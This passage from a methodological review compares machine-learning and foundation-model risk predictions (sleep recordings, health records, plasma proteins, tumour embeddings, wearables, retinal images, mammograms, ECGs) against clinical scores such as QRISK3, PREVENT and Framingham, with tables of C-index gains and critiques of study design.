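A second sleep model has a clinical comparator, but one that is easy to beat. In *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, Bilal, Araujo and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on more than 10,000 recordings from the Cleveland Clinic to recognise sleep stages, breathing events and drops in blood oxygen. They then sorted patients into five groups by the similarity of their embeddings and compared the groups' later health.

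After adjustment for age and sex, people in the highest-risk group died at 2.7 times the rate of those in the lowest (interval 1.9 to 3.8). In the Sleep Heart Health Study the ratio was 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3). The comparator was the apnoea–hypopnoea index, which is how many times per hour breathing stops or becomes shallow. Its severity categories predicted outcomes poorly.

But doctors use that index to diagnose sleep apnoea, not to predict death. Hazard ratios also make it hard to judge how much the groups would improve a prediction. Suppose the highest-risk group contains 5% of patients, who die at 2.7 times the rate of everyone else. This group would account for about 12% of deaths, and a model using only membership in it would have a C-index of about 0.54. Comparing a Cox model on age, sex and existing illnesses with one that also included the groups would measure the improvement directly.

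### Health records

BEHRT, the health-record transformer described earlier, kept a lead over a refitted QRISK3 in new regions of England, but a smaller one.

TRisk, a later transformer from the same Oxford group, predicts cardiovascular disease from English general-practice records. It reached a C-index of 0.910 in people aged 25 to 84 and ranked their risk better than QRISK3 did.

The wide age range makes 0.910 look more impressive than it is. In the study by Livingstone and colleagues, QRISK3 scored 0.863 in women and 0.832 in men over the same ages, and much lower within narrower age bands. Subtracting these values from 0.910 would not give a valid ΔC, because they come from different patients and were calculated separately for women and men.

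TRisk's developers report that it still outperformed QRISK3 within groups of similar age, and that its C-index depended less on the age range than QRISK3's did. This is stronger evidence of added value than the overall figure. A sequence of prescriptions and tests can show how long someone has been ill and how closely doctors are monitoring them, which QRISK3's list of conditions only partly captures. But these signals depend on how doctors in one health system work, which may be why BEHRT's performance fell more in new regions than QRISK3's did.

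### Proteins and heart failure

The clearest gain over a clinical score's own inputs comes from a study that did not use an embedding. In *Large-scale plasma proteomics improves prediction of heart failure among MASLD individuals*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 17,091 UK Biobank participants with fatty liver disease linked to metabolic problems such as excess weight and diabetes. Over a median of 13.6 years, 953 of them developed heart failure.

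The researchers started with 2,911 blood proteins. They kept the 301 that were associated with heart failure after adjustment for PREVENT's inputs, then used a lasso to reduce these to 37. The lasso penalised the proteins but not the clinical predictors.

What they call the PREVENT model is a new Cox model on PREVENT's inputs, including the three optional ones, so the proteins had no advantage from local fitting. The results are for 4,272 people whom the researchers had set aside at random, about 240 of whom should have developed heart failure:

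| Predictors | C-index (95% interval) | Gain over PREVENT's inputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT's inputs | 0.723 (0.691–0.755) | – |
| 37 proteins | 0.802 (0.772–0.832) | 0.078 (0.060–0.096) |
| Both | 0.805 (0.776–0.835) | 0.082 (0.064–0.100) |
| PREVENT's inputs and 5 proteins | 0.769 | 0.046 (0.027–0.064) |

An unrelated marker would need an AUC of about 0.73 to produce a gain of 0.082. That gain is almost the same as the 0.081 that the heart-motion embedding from MRI scans added to a refitted heart failure score. Once the proteins were in the model, PREVENT's inputs added only 0.003. The proteins apparently reflect most of the damage from age, high blood pressure and diabetes.

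The strongest predictor was NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide that hospitals already measure to help diagnose heart failure. A clinic deciding whether to pay for a large protein panel would therefore want to know how much the other 36 proteins add to PREVENT and NT-proBNP together.

The results also depend on how far ahead the model predicts:

| Horizon | AUC, PREVENT's inputs | AUC, 37 proteins | AUC, both |
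|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.652 | 0.835 | 0.822 |
| 10 years | 0.711 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| 15 years | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.846 |

The combined model's lead falls from 0.170 at five years to 0.085 at fifteen, as expected if some participants already had a failing heart when they gave blood. Finding these people early could be valuable, but it is closer to diagnosis than to long-term prediction. The researchers checked that individual proteins stayed associated with heart failure after they excluded cases from the first two years. Recalculating the C-indices with the same exclusion would show how much of the 0.082 gain comes from those early cases.

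The study population also matters, since 0.723 is far below what PREVENT's developers reported for heart failure. Xiong and colleagues identified fatty liver mainly with a formula based on BMI, waist size and two blood tests, so almost everyone in the study was overweight and BMI was less useful for distinguishing their risk. The gain from the proteins could be smaller in the general population. The study also has no external validation, because the test patients came from the same cohort as the training patients.

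An ordinary penalised regression on 37 named proteins gave a large gain, and it is clear which measurements produced it. An embedding of the same 2,911 proteins would have to predict better than this model to justify the extra complexity.

### Embeddings of tumours

In cancer research, the usual baseline is what is already known about the tumour. In *Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings*, Song, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted survival in 7,982 patients with 32 types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. They used three frozen foundation models, one each for gene activity, microscope slides of the tumour and the text of pathology reports, and checked that none had been trained on the archive.

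For each type of data, they reduced the embedding to 256 principal components and fitted a Cox model with a ridge penalty. They then combined the resulting risk scores in a second, small Cox model. The C-indices are averages over five folds:

| Predictors | C-index |
|---|---|
| Demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity) | 0.630 |
| Cancer type | 0.737 |
| Cancer type and demographics | 0.747 |
| Gene-activity embedding | 0.750 |
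| Slide embedding | 0.754 |
| Report embedding | 0.752 |
| All three embeddings | 0.788 |
| All three and demographics | 0.795 |
| All three, demographics and cancer type | 0.793 |

Each embedding alone scores about 0.75, but cancer type alone reaches 0.737. Some cancers kill much faster than others, so a model that recognises the type can rank most pairs of patients correctly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that no single embedding did substantially better than the handful of clinical variables, and the best embedding scored only 0.007 higher.

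When the researchers kept only four components of each embedding, adding cancer type to the full combination raised the C-index from 0.680 to 0.749. With 64 components, adding it left the C-index at 0.788, because the embeddings already encoded cancer type.

Combining all three embeddings with demographics gave a gain of 0.048 over cancer type and demographics. This is a fair test of added information because the researchers fitted every model to the same patients. However, the clinical model omits cancer stage (how far the cancer has spread), which is among the strongest predictors of survival. Pathology reports often describe stage, so some of the gain may come from information that a doctor could enter as a single number.

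#### Patients with the same cancer

A patient already knows which cancer they have, so C-indices within each type are more relevant. These are much lower. For the eight most common types in the archive, the combined model averages 0.73, compared with 0.63 for demographics. The averages for the single embeddings are between 0.63 and 0.67. Four of the eight show how much the results vary:

| Cancer | Demographics | Gene activity | Slides | Reports | Combined |
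|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.637 | 0.573 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.720 |
| Kidney (clear cell) | 0.600 | 0.673 | 0.685 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| Lung (adenocarcinoma) | 0.530 | 0.620 | 0.617 | 0.645 | 0.687 |
| Thyroid | 0.885 | 0.619 | 0.749 | 0.619 | 0.787 |

The combined model had a higher C-index than demographics in seven of the eight cancer types, by 0.08 to 0.17. These gains are stronger evidence than the overall figures because a model cannot achieve them by recognising the type of cancer.

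Thyroid cancer is the exception. Demographics alone reached a C-index of 0.885, and adding the embeddings lowered it by about 0.10. Few people die of thyroid cancer, and those who do are mostly old. The combined model used one set of weights for all 32 cancers, so it gave age too little weight for thyroid cancer. The small number of deaths also makes these figures unreliable.

The way the researchers combined the scores may have reduced the measured benefit of the embeddings. They estimated the weights of the second Cox model on the same patients they had used to fit the risk scores, without out-of-fold predictions, so the embedding scores probably received too much weight compared with demographics and cancer type.

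Song and colleagues balanced the five folds by age, sex, race, ethnicity, cancer type and deaths, but not by hospital. Slides from the same hospital can have similar staining and come from the same scanners, so a model may learn which hospitals treat sicker patients. A test on a separate set of hospitals would show whether the gain of 0.048 persists there.

### Predicting a Framingham score from a wearable

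Some papers mention the Framingham risk score without comparing their models against it. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset and benchmark for wearables, with more than 67 million hours of recordings from 11,894 iPhone and Apple Watch users. One of the benchmark's 32 prediction tasks is to estimate a person's Framingham risk from steps, heart rate, sleep and other signals.

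In this task, the model has to reproduce the Framingham score. A good result means the wearable data contain much of the same information as the score. It does not mean the model predicts heart attacks as well as Framingham does, and it gives no reason to expect the two together to do better.

A wearable model that only reproduces the score adds nothing to it, even if the copy is perfect. A copy with random error is like the embedding in the earlier example, which had an AUC of 0.68 and added nothing to a score with an AUC of 0.75.

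A model could also do well on the task mainly by estimating age, which has a large weight in the Framingham score. Younger and older people differ in how much they walk, how they sleep and how fast their hearts beat.

Predicting Framingham risk can still be useful, because a watch could be used to identify people who are likely to have a high score so that they can have their blood pressure and cholesterol measured. Esmaeilpour and colleagues used wearable data to estimate the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol. PREVENT uses both cholesterol values, so the estimate could substitute for a missing blood test but would add little once the test was available.

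Schuetz and colleagues warn against reading their results as prospective risk prediction. The medical conditions in their data are self-reported and have no diagnosis dates, so a recording may come from before or after the disease began. The participants, whose median age is 39, are also far from typical patients for a cardiovascular score, and half contributed about a week of data or less.

In the benchmark, foundation models performed strongly, but carefully tuned older methods such as XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees, remained highly competitive. This agrees with HealthFormer's results against the raw measurements.

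### Electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and mammograms

In several studies, single images and short recordings have added little or nothing to clinical scores. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina and tested it on UK Biobank participants. It predicted major cardiovascular events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, the European risk score of the time. Combining the two left the AUC at 0.72. The network could also estimate age, sex, smoking and blood pressure from the photographs, which would explain why it added so little.

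In 2025, Jennifer Barraclough and colleagues reported a similar result for a model that predicts first cardiovascular events from routine mammograms and age. In 49,196 Australian women, 3,392 of whom had an event, the model's C-index was 0.72, about the same as PREVENT's. Matching PREVENT has no obvious benefit for a clinic that already has the score's inputs. But many women have regular mammograms and no recent cholesterol test, and the model could estimate their risk at almost no extra cost.

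Electrocardiograms have done better, at least for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat they can help detect. In 2022, Shaan Khurshid and colleagues compared a neural network that uses electrocardiograms with CHARGE-AF, the clinical score for this condition. The network had a higher AUC than the score at the hospital where they trained it, but a lower one in UK Biobank (0.705 against 0.732). Combining the two gave the highest AUC in both places, including 0.746 in UK Biobank.

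This result matches the earlier example of an embedding that predicts less well than a score but still improves prediction when added to it. Someone who saw only a head-to-head test in UK Biobank would have dismissed the electrocardiogram. The gain of 0.014 is much smaller than CARDINAL's lead over PREVENT, but it was measured in patients outside the training hospital and against a score built for the outcome under study.

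### The main comparisons side by side

The gains below are differences in C-index, except for BEHRT's, which are differences in AUC. "Fitted locally" means the researchers estimated the comparator's coefficients on their own data.

| Data and outcome | People tested (events) | Comparator | Fitted locally? | Gain (95% interval) | External validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep recording, death (Thapa and colleagues) | 5,019 (224) | Age, sex, BMI, race or ethnicity | Yes | 0.05 (no interval for the difference) | Not for death; heart outcomes in a second cohort, after fitting there |
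| Health record, heart failure (BEHRT) | Part of a cohort of 955,000 | QRISK3 | Yes | 0.059 in familiar regions, 0.026 in new ones | New regions of the same country |
| 37 proteins, heart failure (Xiong and colleagues) | 4,272 (about 240) | PREVENT's inputs | Yes | 0.082 (0.064–0.100) | None |
| 5 proteins, heart failure (Xiong and colleagues) | 4,272 (about 240) | PREVENT's inputs | Yes | 0.046 (0.027–0.064) | None |
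| Three tumour embeddings with demographics, death (Song and colleagues) | 7,982, in five folds | Cancer type and demographics | Yes | 0.048 (no interval) | None |
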